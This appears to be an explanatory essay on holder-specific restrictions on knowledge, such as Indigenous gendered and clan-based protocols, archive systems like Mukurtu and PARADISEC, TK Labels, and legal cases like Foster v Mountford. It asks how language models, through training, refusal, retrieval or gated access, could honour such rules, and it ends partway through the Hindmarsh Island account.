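# Holder-specific restrictions on knowledge and whether AI models can honour them

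## What is a holder-specific restriction on knowledge?

A holder-specific restriction on knowledge is a rule that allows some people to have or pass on a piece of knowledge and denies it to others. Communities keep certain songs and ceremonies for women, for initiated men or for the members of one clan. Governments reserve files for cleared staff, and some professional information is for licensed practitioners only. An archive that follows such a rule may hold a recording that it plays to the women of one community and to nobody else. Local Contexts' *TK Women General* is a ready-made label for this case: communities attach it to material that should circulate only between women in the community. (Local Contexts is an organisation that helps Indigenous communities state their own rules for digital material; TK stands for traditional knowledge.)

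Chatbots mostly follow a different kind of rule, a content restriction, which denies a piece of knowledge to everyone. For example, a chatbot trained not to discuss a certain prescription drug refuses everyone who asks about it. In *SUDOLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) object that this "one-size-fits-all" approach also shuts out licensed healthcare providers, who have the expertise and authority to handle the information.

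### The two rules written as functions

A content restriction depends on the item alone:

c(item) = allow or deny

A holder-specific restriction depends on more:

h(person, item, purpose, occasion) = allow or deny

The first is a special case of the second in which h gives an item the same value for every person, purpose and occasion.

Real rules use all of these variables. They often depend on more than the category a person belongs to. Local Contexts' *TK Women Restricted* is a stricter label, for material that only authorised or initiated women should use, so the answer can differ between two women of the same community, or for one woman before and after her initiation. Local Contexts (2023) also describes two labels that concern purpose. A community uses one to ask people who already have its material not to make money from it, and the other to consent to educational use in places such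 as schools and museums. Local Contexts' *TK Seasonal* concerns occasion and is for material that people traditionally hear or use at a particular time of year. Occasion can also matter in state secrecy. Under the US executive order on classified information, which GovInfo publishes, an agency head may disclose classified material to people who are not eligible for it when there is an imminent threat to life. The material stays classified afterwards, so the exception does not open it to anyone else.

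The restricted item needs to be identified carefully, because "the story" may be two items with different rules. The curriculum of Western Australia's School Curriculum and Standards Authority includes the point that stories and ceremonies have open and closed versions.

An invented case shows what goes wrong when one rule applies to everyone. A woman, her brother and a pharmacist from another town each ask for three things: a recording meant for the women of the siblings' community, a story that belongs to the siblings' family, and a drug reference for licensed professionals. The purpose and occasion of every request are the same.

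| | Women's recording | Family story | Drug reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of the community | allow | allow | deny |
| Her brother | deny | allow | deny |
| Pharmacist from elsewhere | deny | deny | allow |

A content restriction must assign a single value to each column, but every column here contains both permitted and forbidden requests. Denying everything refuses four permitted requests, while allowing everything grants five forbidden ones. The best compromise, which opens the family story and closes the other two items, still gets three of the nine cells wrong: the woman cannot hear her recording, the pharmacist cannot read the drug reference, and the pharmacist can read a stranger's family story. Sorting the items more accurately would not help, because people with different entitlements are asking for the same thing. A rule based only on the person would do no better, since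 every row also contains both permitted and forbidden requests.

There are items for which a content restriction is the right rule, because nobody should have them. The difficulty arises only where entitlements differ.

### To know, to tell, to use and to authorise

In the table, "allow" means "allow to know". Many rules also cover who may share the knowledge, use it or authorise others, and these may be different people.

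Under the US order on classified information, a person may be allowed to know something without being allowed to share it. People may have access only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and they have a "need-to-know", which the order defines as requiring the specific information for a lawful and authorised government function. An agency that receives classified information from another may usually pass it to a third whose staff meet the same conditions. But the originating agency can mark the information so that any further sharing needs its prior authorisation. Staff who read a document with that marking know its contents but may not tell another agency without that authorisation.

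Communities also divide these rights among their members. The librarian Camille Callison told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that non-Indigenous people wrongly assume communities hold all information in common. Callison knows who owns a story and who has the right to pass it on, and would ask that person before writing it down. Other people may well have heard the story without gaining the right to tell it. The Western Australian curriculum similarly distinguishes between the custodians who have the right to share songs, stories and dances and the people who have authority to admit strangers to certain areas of Country, the land to which a community belongs.

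A custodian is a person or group with recognised authority to decide who may receive or tell restricted knowledge. A cultural protocol is a community's own rule on who may see, hear, tell or use knowledge, and when. Custodians need not speak for a whole community. The list of labels at the University of Oregon, for example, has separate ones for a clan, a family and several communities together. These are provenance labels, which identify the primary cultural authority for the material, according to Local Contexts' *TK Labels*. Permission labels list the activities that a community has approved in general, and anyone who wants to do something else has to go to that authority.

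The use of knowledge can be restricted even when anyone may know it. *The Protection of Traditional Knowledge* (2025), a negotiating text from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, treats access and use separately in its draft articles. Where customary law restricts access, one version of the draft would give communities exclusive collective rights to "authorize or prevent access" and use. Where customary law leaves access open, communities would still have a right to attribution, to a share of the benefits and to use that respects the integrity of the knowledge. The draft is not law, and Third World Network reported that negotiators reached no consensus on it in March 2026 and carried it forward unamended.

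Each of the four rights needs its own version of the function h, and the version for telling takes two people, a teller and a hearer. When a custodian authorises someone, that changes the values h takes for that person. For a chatbot, the right to tell matters most. A woman who is entitled to know a story may still have good reason to object if she gets it from a system whose developer never asked a custodian.

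### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy has much the same structure. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, meaning flow that conforms to the norms of its social context, such as healthcare or education. The theory does not equate privacy with secrecy, because a great deal of information ought to flow. Checking a flow against a norm requires specifying the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the "transmission principle" (the terms on which the information passes). The most familiar transmission principle is consent. Others include confidentiality and legal compulsion, and *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) also lists authorisation.

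*Privacy*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, gives the example of health records. Many people would not mind if their doctor shared their records with another doctor, but would mind if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. The sender, subject and type of information are the same in both cases, but the recipient and the terms differ. Nissenbaum gives a less obvious example from US health-privacy rules, under which patients need their psychiatrist's approval to see the notes from their own psychotherapy. The patient is both subject and recipient, yet access still depends on a third party. That rule is hard to describe if privacy means a person's control over their own data.

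Most of h fits this scheme. The person asking is the recipient, the item is a type of information about some subject, and the custodian's permission and the season are terms of transmission. Purpose fits less well. Suppose a user gives an AI assistant medical details to get health advice, and the assistant later draws on them when drafting an email to a colleague. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) treats this as a breach of contextual integrity, because the details have moved into a context with different norms. Anupam Datta, who helped formalise the theory, has argued for a sixth parameter, use. Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded, partly because one company can buy another and so acquire data it could never have obtained by an ordinary transfer.

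The theory also concerns personal information, and a song or ceremony may not be about any one living person. Its central idea still applies. In *Does Information Really Want to be Free?*, Christen (2012) quotes Nissenbaum on appropriate flow to defend the archive she built with Warumungu people in central Australia, where the software matches material to each viewer's profile. Christen objects that public debate allows only two options, open and closed.

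Whether a restriction deserves respect is a separate question. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of settled norms, then tests them against the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context. One objection is that powerful people often shape norms to suit themselves. Nissenbaum concedes that this may be so, but hopes the tests will expose such cases.

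Norms also change, so a rule that engineers recorded correctly last year may be wrong today. Christen stresses that protocols "assume change" and "accept negotiation", but *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) says that attempts to apply contextual integrity to language models tend to encode fixed norms, taken from legal codes, crowdsourced answers or the researchers' own judgement.

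### How a language model holds knowledge, and where a control can act

A language model is a program built around a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly each time to make the correct fragment more probable. If many texts mention that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the model will learn to complete "The capital of Australia is" correctly without consulting a document. Parametric knowledge is what a model has absorbed into its weights in this way, as distinct from text that someone supplies when using it.

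The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual account of how models store facts, in which certain blocks of weights, the feed-forward layers, behave approximately like a store of keys and values. For example, the pattern for "Australia, capital" acts as a key, and the layer's response pushes the output towards "Canberra". *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) analyses the simplest possible store, a single square grid of weights that turns a list of d numbers representing a question into another list representing the answer. The grid has d² entries and can hold about p facts, where p log p = d²/2. Each entry helps to compute the answers to many questions, so an engineer cannot delete one fact by erasing a single entry.

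Full-size models have more structure than this. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) recounts that some researchers have identified "knowledge neurons" that they hold responsible for particular facts. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that the location varies between the models it examines. Early feed-forward layers store much of the factual knowledge in GPT-based models, while in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, more of it is stored in the attention modules, which carry information from one word to another.

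Ordinary training also separates knowledge from the rule that governed it. An archive can keep a label next to a recording, but when a transcript of that recording goes into the training data, nothing links the label to what the model learns. The same weights then serve every user, and the model's answer depends only on those weights, the text it is given and some randomness in the choice of words. Who is asking, why and on what occasion can make a difference only if someone includes that information in the text or checks it outside the model.

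In data filtering, developers leave chosen material out of the training data. In unlearning, they change a finished model's weights so that it no longer holds, or no longer shows, the chosen knowledge. *DETER* (2026) also distinguishes the two by whether they happen before or after training. Both methods produce one set of weights for all users, so both are content restrictions unless developers add something else.

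Refusal is a trained behaviour in which a model declines to state something it may still know. In the common method that Liu and colleagues describe, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, one detailed and one declining, and train the model to favour the second. This training also changes the weights, but it is meant to change what the model says. A refusal could in principle depend on who is asking, for instance if a secret key in the prompt unlocked the answer.

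Retrieval keeps the knowledge outside the model's weights. The system fetches documents when someone asks a question and gives them to the model as text, so an archive can change or withdraw a document without retraining the model. It can also check the person, purpose and occasion before the model receives any text. The surrounding software can enforce the restriction, or developers can train the model to reason about which disclosures are appropriate. With training, as *Privacy Conductor* (2026) points out, "the model still makes the decision".

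Gated access means letting only approved users reach a model, a capability or a set of documents. The operator decides whether to admit a person before they ask any questions. How well this fits a holder-specific restriction depends on how much each gate covers. If a single gate controlled access to a model that could provide all three items in the table, the operator would have to either give the pharmacist access to the women's recording and the family story along with the drug reference, or turn the pharmacist away.

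## How do communities and archives decide who may know what?

Communities with many kinds of restricted knowledge use many rules at once. WSU News, from Washington State University, gives three examples from the Warumungu archive in the town of Tennant Creek: men do not view women's rituals, people who belong to one country do not see images from another without permission, and family members do not view images of relatives who have died.

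Rules based on gender and country usually admit the people closest to the material, but the rule about the dead bars those people from seeing the photograph after a death and does not restrict strangers. Because this rule depends on events, a family may find that they should now avoid a picture they looked at happily last month.

Similar rules can cover names. *Strings of connectedness* (2018), a chapter about museum collections from the Yolngu people of Arnhem Land in northern Australia, refers to a colleague who had recently died as "Dr Gumbula" and leaves out his Yolngu name, as his family wished. Every reader of a book gets the same text, so the chapter had to omit the name for everyone to keep it from the people who should not see it. An archive can restrict access more selectively if it knows who each user is.

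Initiation gives people access to knowledge in stages. Keen's *One ceremony, one song* describes a system of esoteric knowledge that Yolngu men acquire gradually, alongside public ceremonies. Howard Morphy, an anthropologist who studied Yolngu painting, points out that women in parts of Australia also have restricted knowledge, from which they exclude men (Morphy 1999). He also thinks that people have at times exaggerated the role of secrecy in Aboriginal cultures. Access can also depend on the time of year.

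### Knowing a thing and having the right to tell it

In *The Aboriginal Invention of Television in Central Australia 1982-1986*, the anthropologist Eric Michaels (1986) proposed a reason why a community would divide up its knowledge. He argued that Warlpiri culture was "itself information". In his view, kinship is a communication system that brings certain people together and excludes others, which protects both the routes along which information travels and its value.

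The argument makes most sense for knowledge that people hold in memory and pass on by speech. Someone who wants to learn a song must go to a person entitled to teach it, which gives the teacher standing and puts the learner under an obligation. If everyone who had overheard the song could teach it, learners would have no reason to go to its owners. The system still works when many people overhear a song, as long as they leave the teaching to its owners.

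In central Australian ceremony, some people have a duty to know things they do not own. *‘You’re my kwertengerl’* (Gibson, 2018) explains how Anmatyerr and Arrernte people divide the work. The owners of a ceremony, called *merek-artwey*, inherit their rights through their fathers. The managers, called *kwertengerl*, are connected to the same country through their mothers. Managers paint the owners before a performance and make sure everything is done correctly, so they need to know the designs intimately. This knowledge gives them no claim to the designs.

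A Yolngu painting can hang on a public wall while some of its meanings stay restricted. In *Surprising revelations about Aboriginal art*, a review of Morphy's book *Ancestral Connections*, the historian Tim Rowse recounts that Yolngu people place knowledge on a continuum from "outside" to "inside", and that a person gains access to more inside knowledge as they mature. Morphy argues that the most meaningful part of a bark painting is the cross-hatching, which gallery visitors tend to take for decoration while they admire the animals, and that only people with the proper authority may explain what the cross-hatching means.

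The same review describes how the rules changed. Yolngu people once kept certain sacred designs out of circulation altogether, but by the time Morphy wrote, many were in books and galleries. Restrictions remained on who could produce the designs, know their inner meanings or put those meanings into words. Women had also gained more inside knowledge and more responsibility for painting.

People excluded from a secret often know quite a lot about it. According to Morphy, it matters that women and uninitiated men know something of what senior men control, because a secret that nobody has heard of gives its holders no power. People at the same event can also know different things about it. The publisher's summary of Keen's *Knowledge and Secrecy in an Aboriginal Religion* (1994) describes Yolngu people cooperating in rituals that they interpret in entirely different ways.

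Rules about who may know what are hard to write down. Morphy found "no set and agreed body of public or secret knowledge" among the Yolngu, because senior people decide as they go along what to reveal and to whom. An archivist therefore could not get a complete list of restricted items, even if everyone were willing to help.

### How the Warumungu archive matches people to items

On a visit to the National Archives in Darwin, Kimberly Christen and a group of Warumungu people were delighted to find pictures of relatives. Christen recalls that there was anguish too, because the catalogue gave no warning before images of people who had died and showed sacred sites without any connection to the ancestors who had cared for them. Back in Tennant Creek, the group sketched how information travels in the community and imagined how the rules might change. In 2007 they installed their own archive, Mukurtu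 Wumpurrarni-kari, in the Nyinkka Nyunyu Art and Culture Centre. "Mukurtu" is the Warumungu word for a dilly bag, a kind of carrying bag, and elders adapted it to mean a safe keeping place.

The archive decides what to show in four steps:

1. Community managers at the centre set the protocols. They started with family and with relations to places, then added a person's status in the community.
2. Each photograph, recording or document has tags that express the protocols for that item.
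3. Each user creates a profile by stating their own affiliations.
4. The software compares the profile with the tags and shows the user only the items that match.

Christen gives the example of a woman from the Jones family with ties to two areas of country, Patta and Parrta. She sees only the content tagged with those affiliations. Suppose a photograph is tagged "women" and "Patta". She can open it, but her brother cannot, and neither can a woman whose only ties are to some other country. When a person dies, the test is reversed, and belonging to their family becomes a reason to withhold pictures of them.

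In terms of the function h, the profile describes the person and the tags describe the item. People supply both descriptions, and the software only compares them. A visitor could lie about her family, and none of these four steps would detect it. But in Tennant Creek she would be lying in a centre where the staff and other visitors might well know her relatives. The BBC commentator Bill Thompson described the arrangement as a system based on trust, which seems right. The same software would offer much weaker protection on a public website where anyone could invent a profile.

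Other communities wanted something similar but had different rules. The Squamish Nation in Canada needed to follow its clan and family system, and the Citizen Potawatomi Nation in Oklahoma wanted to organise access around its members' 47 families. Maasai people in Kenya wanted to separate material for sale from material for internal use. Christen and her collaborators therefore launched a general version, Mukurtu CMS, in December 2010. The software is free and has no fixed list of categories, so each community defines its own. Administrators can also assign a status such as "tribal member", so a community need not rely entirely on what people say about themselves.

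### Who may process a women-only recording?

Before an archive can decide who may hear a recording, somebody has to digitise it, which usually means listening to it. Kell and Booker (2018), in *Working with ‘Women Only’*, describe how they dealt with this at PARADISEC, an archive that three Australian universities have run since 2003. Two researchers, Linda Barwick and Jane Lloyd, had recorded women's songs on cassettes in central Australia in the 1990s. Only women may sing or hear these songs, and a man who heard them could fall ill. The cassettes were becoming fragile, so the recordings would eventually have been lost if nobody had digitised them.

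The archive therefore had women do every job, from recording the songs and carrying the tapes to entering the catalogue data and digitising the sound. Staff covered the tapes, stored them separately and clearly labelled both the physical and digital items so that nobody would play one by accident. The audio engineer then cut long recordings into individual songs and reduced the tape hiss. Women in the communities listened to the results and sent back more information about the songs, which the data administrator added to the private catalogue.

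This takes staff that many archives do not have. Kell and Booker cite an estimate from 2000 that 5% of people in audio engineering were women. An archive without a woman engineer must break the rule or leave the recordings unplayed.

Being a woman is also not enough to be trusted with restricted material. Aboriginal women have felt betrayed by female anthropologists who published material they were entitled to hear in the community but not to pass on. The PARADISEC project relied on fieldworkers whom the singers already knew and trusted, and an Aboriginal organisation guided the work.

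In PARADISEC's catalogue, unlike the Warumungu archive, a user can open a closed item only if someone has given permission and entered that user's name in the item's access field. This is slower than matching by category, but it works when two women from the same community have different entitlements. For some items, everyone can read the description but only named users can open the file. For other collections, the archive also hides the descriptions, which helps when a title or place name would itself reveal too much. Depositors can change the conditions at any time, for instance when funeral customs require a restriction.

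### Protocols for libraries and archives

Most restricted material is held by institutions that the communities it came from did not design. In 1995 a network of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander library workers and their colleagues produced protocols for Australian libraries and archives. Thieberger, Aird and colleagues (2024) summarise the 2012 version in *The New Protectionism*. Under the protocols, institutions should include Indigenous people on their governing bodies, digitise material in ways that respect cultural protocols, and use digital copies to return it to communities. They should also avoid giving access to secret, sacred or sensitive items through websites and online catalogues. This last rule is a content restriction. A library cannot tell who is reading its public website, so it leaves the item off for everyone, but it can still show it to the right people in another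 way.

The Protocols for Native American Archival Materials apply similar ideas in the United States. A group of Native and non-Native archivists, librarians, curators and scholars drafted them in 2006. Under the protocols, institutions should consult the communities from which material came, learn which items are sensitive, and consider restricting or returning them. These recommendations were controversial in a profession that values open access. A Society of American Archivists task force reported on the protocols in 2008, but the society did not endorse them until 2018.

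Both sets of protocols assume that an archive can find the right people to ask. Thieberger and colleagues, a group of Indigenous and non-Indigenous researchers, argue that institutions often cannot, and that many now close material by default. They call this "the new protectionism" and say it shuts out Indigenous people themselves. In 2009, for example, Tiwi women from islands north of Darwin wanted copies of recordings held by a national institute in Canberra. The institute told them it could not digitise the recordings until elders had listened to them and assessed any restrictions, but the elders could not listen until the institute had digitised them. Elders travelled to Canberra and found almost everything unavailable, partly because nobody could trace the copyright holders. The institute delivered some of the files eight months later.

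Catalogues can also point to the wrong custodian. Michael Aird, who co-wrote the article, found a British museum's photographs of an Aboriginal man whom the catalogue placed in Western Australia. He compared them with copies in other collections and worked out that they were taken in Brisbane, on the other side of the continent. If the museum had first required permission from a Western Australian community, Aird could not have looked at the pictures and might never have discovered the mistake. Some material has no single custodian. The entertainment song *wanji wanji* spread between communities across more than half of Australia, and people in many places sing it freely.

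Thieberger and colleagues prefer to open material when there is no sign that it is sensitive, and to remove it if someone objects. They report that PARADISEC has never received a takedown request in the 20 years it has offered to remove items. That is encouraging, but weaker evidence than it looks, since people cannot object to a recording they do not know is online. The approach also works better for word lists, where removal can correct a mistake, than for secret songs. If a man hears a recording of a women's ceremony, he still knows what he heard after the archive removes it.

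### Labels, Notices and the Passamaquoddy recordings

Traditional Knowledge Labels are for material already circulating, often in places the community does not control. Anderson, Hudson and colleagues, in *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data*, count 30 Labels, including a related set for biological and genetic material. Besides the provenance and permission Labels, there are protocol Labels, which communities use to state their rules for sharing, such as rules about gender and season. Every Label has a standard icon that people around the world can recognise and a unique identifier that software can track. The community can rewrite the title and description in its own words and language.

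Only communities apply Labels. Museums, libraries and researchers use Notices, which have fixed wording. An institution can attach a Disclosure Notice to a collection without a community's approval when it thinks Indigenous people may have rights or interests in it. The Notice is often a placeholder until the community adds Labels. Collections Care Notices concern how staff should handle particular items, but an institution may use them only after consulting the community's authorities. The Smithsonian's National Museum of the American Indian has applied them across 50,000 items it cannot yet return.

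Neither tool controls access. A Label shows readers whose material they are looking at and what that community expects of them, but anyone who can open the file can ignore it. Local Contexts calls both tools "extra-legal", meaning that they work outside existing legislation. They may also be applied to material that has a licence with different terms. For example, a researcher who owns the copyright in a photograph might release it for anyone to reuse, and the community might then add a Label marking it for community use only. Anderson and colleagues recommend that the parties talk to each other in such cases.

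The Passamaquoddy recordings show what Labels can do. In March 1890, Jesse Walter Fewkes, an amateur anthropologist, recorded Passamaquoddy people in Maine on wax cylinders, which are among the earliest sound recordings known in the United States. The cylinders went to a museum at Harvard, disappeared, turned up again in the 1970s and ended up in the Library of Congress. The library's catalogue listed them as the Fewkes recordings, with Harvard as the rights holder. It did not record that the songs were Passamaquoddy narratives, in the community's own language and from its land. The community received cassette copies in the early 1980s, but the cylinders were in such poor condition that listeners could hardly make out the songs.

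Better technology made a new transfer possible, and in 2015 the library began working with Donald Soctomah, the Tribe's historian. The library returned digital copies without asking for any information in exchange. Elders and speakers of the language then listened to them, identified songs and names, and discussed what to share. For more than 70% of the recordings, they agreed to share the songs and their meanings with the public for educational reasons. They required the library to include Passamaquoddy names in the catalogue and to direct people to the Tribe as the primary authority, and they prohibited commercial use of the recordings.

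To record these terms, the library made a place for Labels in its catalogue format and added a data field for Indigenous cultural authority. It can now record such terms for its other collections. The work covered only 31 cylinders, but building the relationship took several years, longer than the software changes.

The account comes from people who helped create the Labels and took part in the project, and it covers trust and recognition more than whether the public followed the conditions. A listener could still copy a song and sell it, and a program gathering training data for an AI model could copy the sound without the Label. The clearest gain is in showing who has authority over the songs. The old catalogue listed Harvard as their owner, but anyone who wants to know what they may do with a song can now find out whom to ask.

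### India's library for patent examiners

India's Traditional Knowledge Digital Library restricts access for a different reason. In 1995 the US patent office granted a patent on using turmeric to heal wounds, though people in India had used it that way for centuries. India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research challenged the patent with evidence from old texts, and the office cancelled it in 1997. Examiners are supposed to reject an application if the invention is already known, but few of them can search medical texts in Sanskrit, Arabic, Persian, Urdu or Tamil. So in 2001 the Indian government began compiling remedies from such texts into a database, with descriptions in English, French, German, Spanish and Japanese.

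Patent offices got access to the library by signing agreements with India, starting with the European Patent Office in 2009. Their staff could use it only to search for earlier knowledge and examine applications. They could not show its contents to third parties unless they needed to cite an entry against an application. In 2022 the Indian cabinet approved a plan to open the library to other users in phases, through paid subscriptions.

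Here access depends on a person's job and purpose, not on their family, gender or stage of life, and one agreement covers a whole patent office. The government acts as custodian and does not need to consult a healer about each request. Most of the knowledge comes from existing books, so it is not secret. The agreements protect the translated and searchable collection, which would be useful to companies looking for products as well as to the examiners who assess their patents.

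This is much easier to administer than the Warumungu rules, because a contract can define "patent examination" in advance and an office can discipline an employee who misuses the database. The system can be this simple because India wanted to stop strangers from claiming exclusive rights to widely known remedies, and it didn't need to control which member of an Indian family could learn a remedy from whom.

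### Does software freeze living rules?

In January 2008, within months of the Warumungu archive's opening, readers of the technology website Slashdot debated a report that described the archive as a new form of digital rights management, the technical locks that media companies use to control copying. One commenter, who had worked with Aboriginal people in central Australia, objected that culture is dynamic and that software would turn it into rigid rules. The commenter wrote that the elders naturally supported the archive because they were conservatives who resisted change, and asked about young people who wanted to dissent.

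Anthropology gives this objection some support. According to Keen's thesis, older Yolngu men need the authority they gain from controlling secret ceremonies to sustain a marriage system in which some men have many wives. If Keen is right, the rules about knowledge also helped older men keep power, and a young man or a woman might have had good reason to want different rules. An archive that enforces whatever senior people decide could strengthen their position.

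In *The Functioning of Indigenous Cultural Protocols in Australia's Contemporary Art World*, Riphagen and Stolte (2016) examine two cases in which someone broke a protocol, and conclude that protocols do not automatically protect Indigenous individuals equally. They agree that protocols are useful because they raise awareness, change behaviour and help people to correct unauthorised uses. But people in these disputes often invoke the authority of "the Indigenous community", while those with cultural connections to the object do not always have a clear say in what happens to it. The cases show that an institution can follow "the community" and still overlook the person with the strongest claim, although they come from the art world and do not show that the Warumungu archive has the same fault.

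Christen replies that communities using Mukurtu can add, change or delete their rules and categories at any time. She also argues that people apply a double standard when they praise social networks for letting individuals choose who sees their posts but become suspicious when a community makes the same kind of choice about its own material. She rejects the comparison with corporate locks because Mukurtu lets communities control access to their own heritage.

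The reply answers the complaint about freezing better than the complaint about elders. Software that people can edit need not fix a rule forever, although an out-of-date tag will go on excluding people until somebody changes it. But changing a protocol requires manager or administrator access, which a dissenting member may not have. Christen's claim that the software does not close anyone out is also too strong, because the software is designed to withhold items from people whose profiles do not match. Whether that is fair depends on how the community chooses its managers and whether members can challenge them, which were questions long before the archive existed.

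### Custodians who answer for their decisions

Museums in Australia have large collections of sacred objects from Anmatyerr and Arrernte country, along with songs and films that the ethnographer T.G.H. Strehlow recorded. Government policy has favoured returning sacred objects, but the senior men who discussed the collections with Gibson between 2013 and 2016 disagreed about this. One elder recognised an object of his father's from Strehlow's notes and wanted it back for use in ceremonies. Others thought it would be wrong to ask for objects back, because their elders had sold them knowingly. When Gibson played recordings of restricted initiation songs to men in one community, some thought the recordings were too dangerous to keep there, and one suggested giving them to a white person to look after.

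Several men suggested instead that museum staff should act as *kwertengerl*, the managers who know a ceremony and look after it for its owners. A group of men visiting Melbourne Museum in 2013 called the manager of its restricted collections "our kwertengerl". Two years later, at a meeting with curators, two Arrernte men proposed that museum staff wear badges with the title. A curator in this role would know restricted things without gaining any right to them, and would owe the owners a personal duty of care. Gibson warns against taking the idea too literally, since real managers are relatives of the owners, but it does reflect the men's wish for a particular person they could hold responsible.

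To restrict items to their owners, a museum has to know who the owners are. The Strehlow Research Centre in Alice Springs has begun to record the names of men with rights to particular items. Staff must keep updating the list as elders die and families reconsider who may see what. The centre already rules on requests for access, and Gibson warns that it could end up judging disputes over cultural rights that it has no authority to settle.

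The system therefore depends on staff recognising the person asking, or knowing someone who can vouch for them, and on having a custodian to consult when the list gives no answer. The custodian may decide differently for two people whose recorded details are the same, or change a decision after a death in the family. This process is slow, and it fails when nobody can find the right custodian, as the Tiwi women discovered, but it lets an archive follow rules that nobody has managed to write down in full.

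## Does a restriction still bind once the knowledge is public?

Museums and archives can follow a custodian's rule only for material they still control, and much restricted knowledge passed out of their control long ago. Anthropologists printed it in books, museums put photographs online, and volunteers summarised the books on Wikipedia, often without asking any custodian. An elder can negotiate with a museum, but not with everyone who owns a copy of a book. Developers train language models on such books and web pages, so what they owe to custodians depends partly on whether a restriction still applies after publication.

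### The case for free use

One view is that a restriction ends when the knowledge is published, because a published secret cannot be made secret again. If fifty university libraries hold a book that describes a ceremony, leaving the ceremony out of an encyclopaedia only gives people who can use those libraries an advantage over everyone else. Enforcing the restriction after publication also burdens careful readers without changing what careless ones do.

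Old publications can also matter a great deal to the people they describe. Where governments and missions separated families, a book may be the best surviving account of a language or a ceremony. *CultureStrong Platforms* (Janke, Wright and Langford, 2026), a white paper for Wikimedia Australia, summarises research in which more than thirty Indigenous people discussed Wikipedia. They worried about its accuracy and who controls it, but many thought it could help people reconnect with their communities. A rule that closes published material would also shut out people trying to reconnect.

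Free access also protects people who disagree with the custodians. A claim about secret knowledge can determine where a road goes or who speaks for a family. If only custodians may discuss the knowledge, nobody else can check the claim, including members of the same community who think it is wrong. And a community's rule binds only the people who live under it. A church may ask its members to keep a rite private, but a journalist who learns about the rite never agreed to do so, and few people would want a law that treated her as if she had.

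### The case that the duty survives

The opposing argument starts with consent. An anthropologist who learned a secret as a trusted guest had no right to publish it, so publishing it could not give his readers a right he never had. Similarly, someone who buys a stolen painting does not usually become its owner, however many dealers have handled it. Unlike the painting's owner, the original holders of the knowledge still have it after the theft, but its disclosure injures them, and each new reader adds to that injury.

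Publication also comes in degrees. A determined reader can still find a monograph that went out of print in the 1970s, so it is public in that sense. But a woman in a desert community might never have come across it, and the rule against her learning its contents would still have worked. If a chatbot repeats those contents when she asks about her grandfather's country, the rule fails for the first time, decades after publication.

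"Public domain" is a copyright term for works that copyright does not cover. Defenders of free use often apply it to restricted knowledge that has become public, but a work can be in the public domain whether or not the people it describes agreed to its publication. Janke and her co-authors, who are lawyers, argue that knowledge keeps its connection to a community after someone puts it online. They quote a Māori contributor who was writing a Wikipedia biography of a nineteenth-century chief. She found material that under Māori custom was not hers to share, and asked why Wikipedia should consider her article less worthy if she withheld it.

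A critic can usually call a tradition unjust or invented without repeating its contents, which answers most of the worry about dissenters. The worry remains for disputes in which the contents are the evidence.

The first position is right that publication ends secrecy, but whether people may pass the knowledge on seems to depend on how they got it. The duty not to pass it on is clearest for someone who received the knowledge in confidence, and weakest for a stranger who read it in good faith. The duty of a company that copies millions of books is harder to judge. The company has more means to ask about restrictions than any individual reader, but it may not know that it should ask about a particular page.

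### Foster v Mountford and the law of confidence

The law of confidence lets a court stop someone from revealing information they received on the understanding that they would keep it private. The court can also stop a publisher who gets the information from that person from publishing it. The claimant does not need to own a copyright.

The anthropologist Charles Mountford did fieldwork in central Australia in the 1930s and 1940s. His book *Nomads of the Australian Desert* (1976) described and illustrated secret ceremonies that Pitjantjatjara men had shown him in confidence, according to Wikipedia's *Charles P. Mountford*. Members of the Pitjantjatjara Council asked the Supreme Court of the Northern Territory to stop publication there without first hearing the other side. In Foster v Mountford, the court agreed and blocked the book on grounds of confidence. Antons (2009), in *Foster v Mountford*,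 calls this the first Australian decision to take account of Aboriginal customary rights to secrecy.

The order was temporary, made before any full trial, and applied only in the Northern Territory. It could not recall copies that people elsewhere already owned. The claim also relied on a short chain of disclosure that a judge could follow, from particular men to Mountford and then to his publisher. Few communities could trace a paragraph in a chatbot's answer back to a broken promise.

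The dispute returned six years later, after Mountford's death, when an auctioneer in Melbourne advertised more than a thousand of his lantern slides. More than a hundred showed secret ceremonies (Howie 1982, *Pitjantjatjara Council Inc and Peter Nganingu v John Lowe and Lyn Bender*). The Pitjantjatjara Council argued that Mountford had taken the pictures as confidential information for his own use. The Supreme Court of Victoria ordered the owner to hand over any slides that recorded Pitjantjatjara religious or philosophical traditions. Council representatives inspected them and picked out the secret ones, and the court declared that the council owned those slides and their negatives on behalf of three peoples.

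That went further than the 1976 order, since the custodians decided which images were restricted and ended up owning them. But the slides were physical objects in one person's possession, and the council stopped the auction before anyone could buy them. A court cannot do the same for images that are already on thousands of computers.

A duty of confidence gets weaker as the information spreads. In 1988 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to keep barring newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a former spy's memoir that was already on sale around the world. Yet it made the *Sunday Times* give up the profits from an extract it had printed before the book came out in America. A publisher could therefore owe money for its part in a leak even when banning publication had become pointless.

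### The Hindmarsh Island envelopes

In 1994 a company needed a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia before it could expand its marina. A committee representing Ngarrindjeri people asked the federal minister for Aboriginal affairs, Robert Tickner, to protect the area. Tickner appointed a law professor, Cheryl Saunders, to write the report he needed before deciding. Doreen Kartinyeri, a custodian, told some restricted women's knowledge to Saunders and to an anthropologist, Deane Fergie. Fergie recorded it in one appendix to her own report, assessed it in a second, and put each in an envelope marked "To be read by women only".

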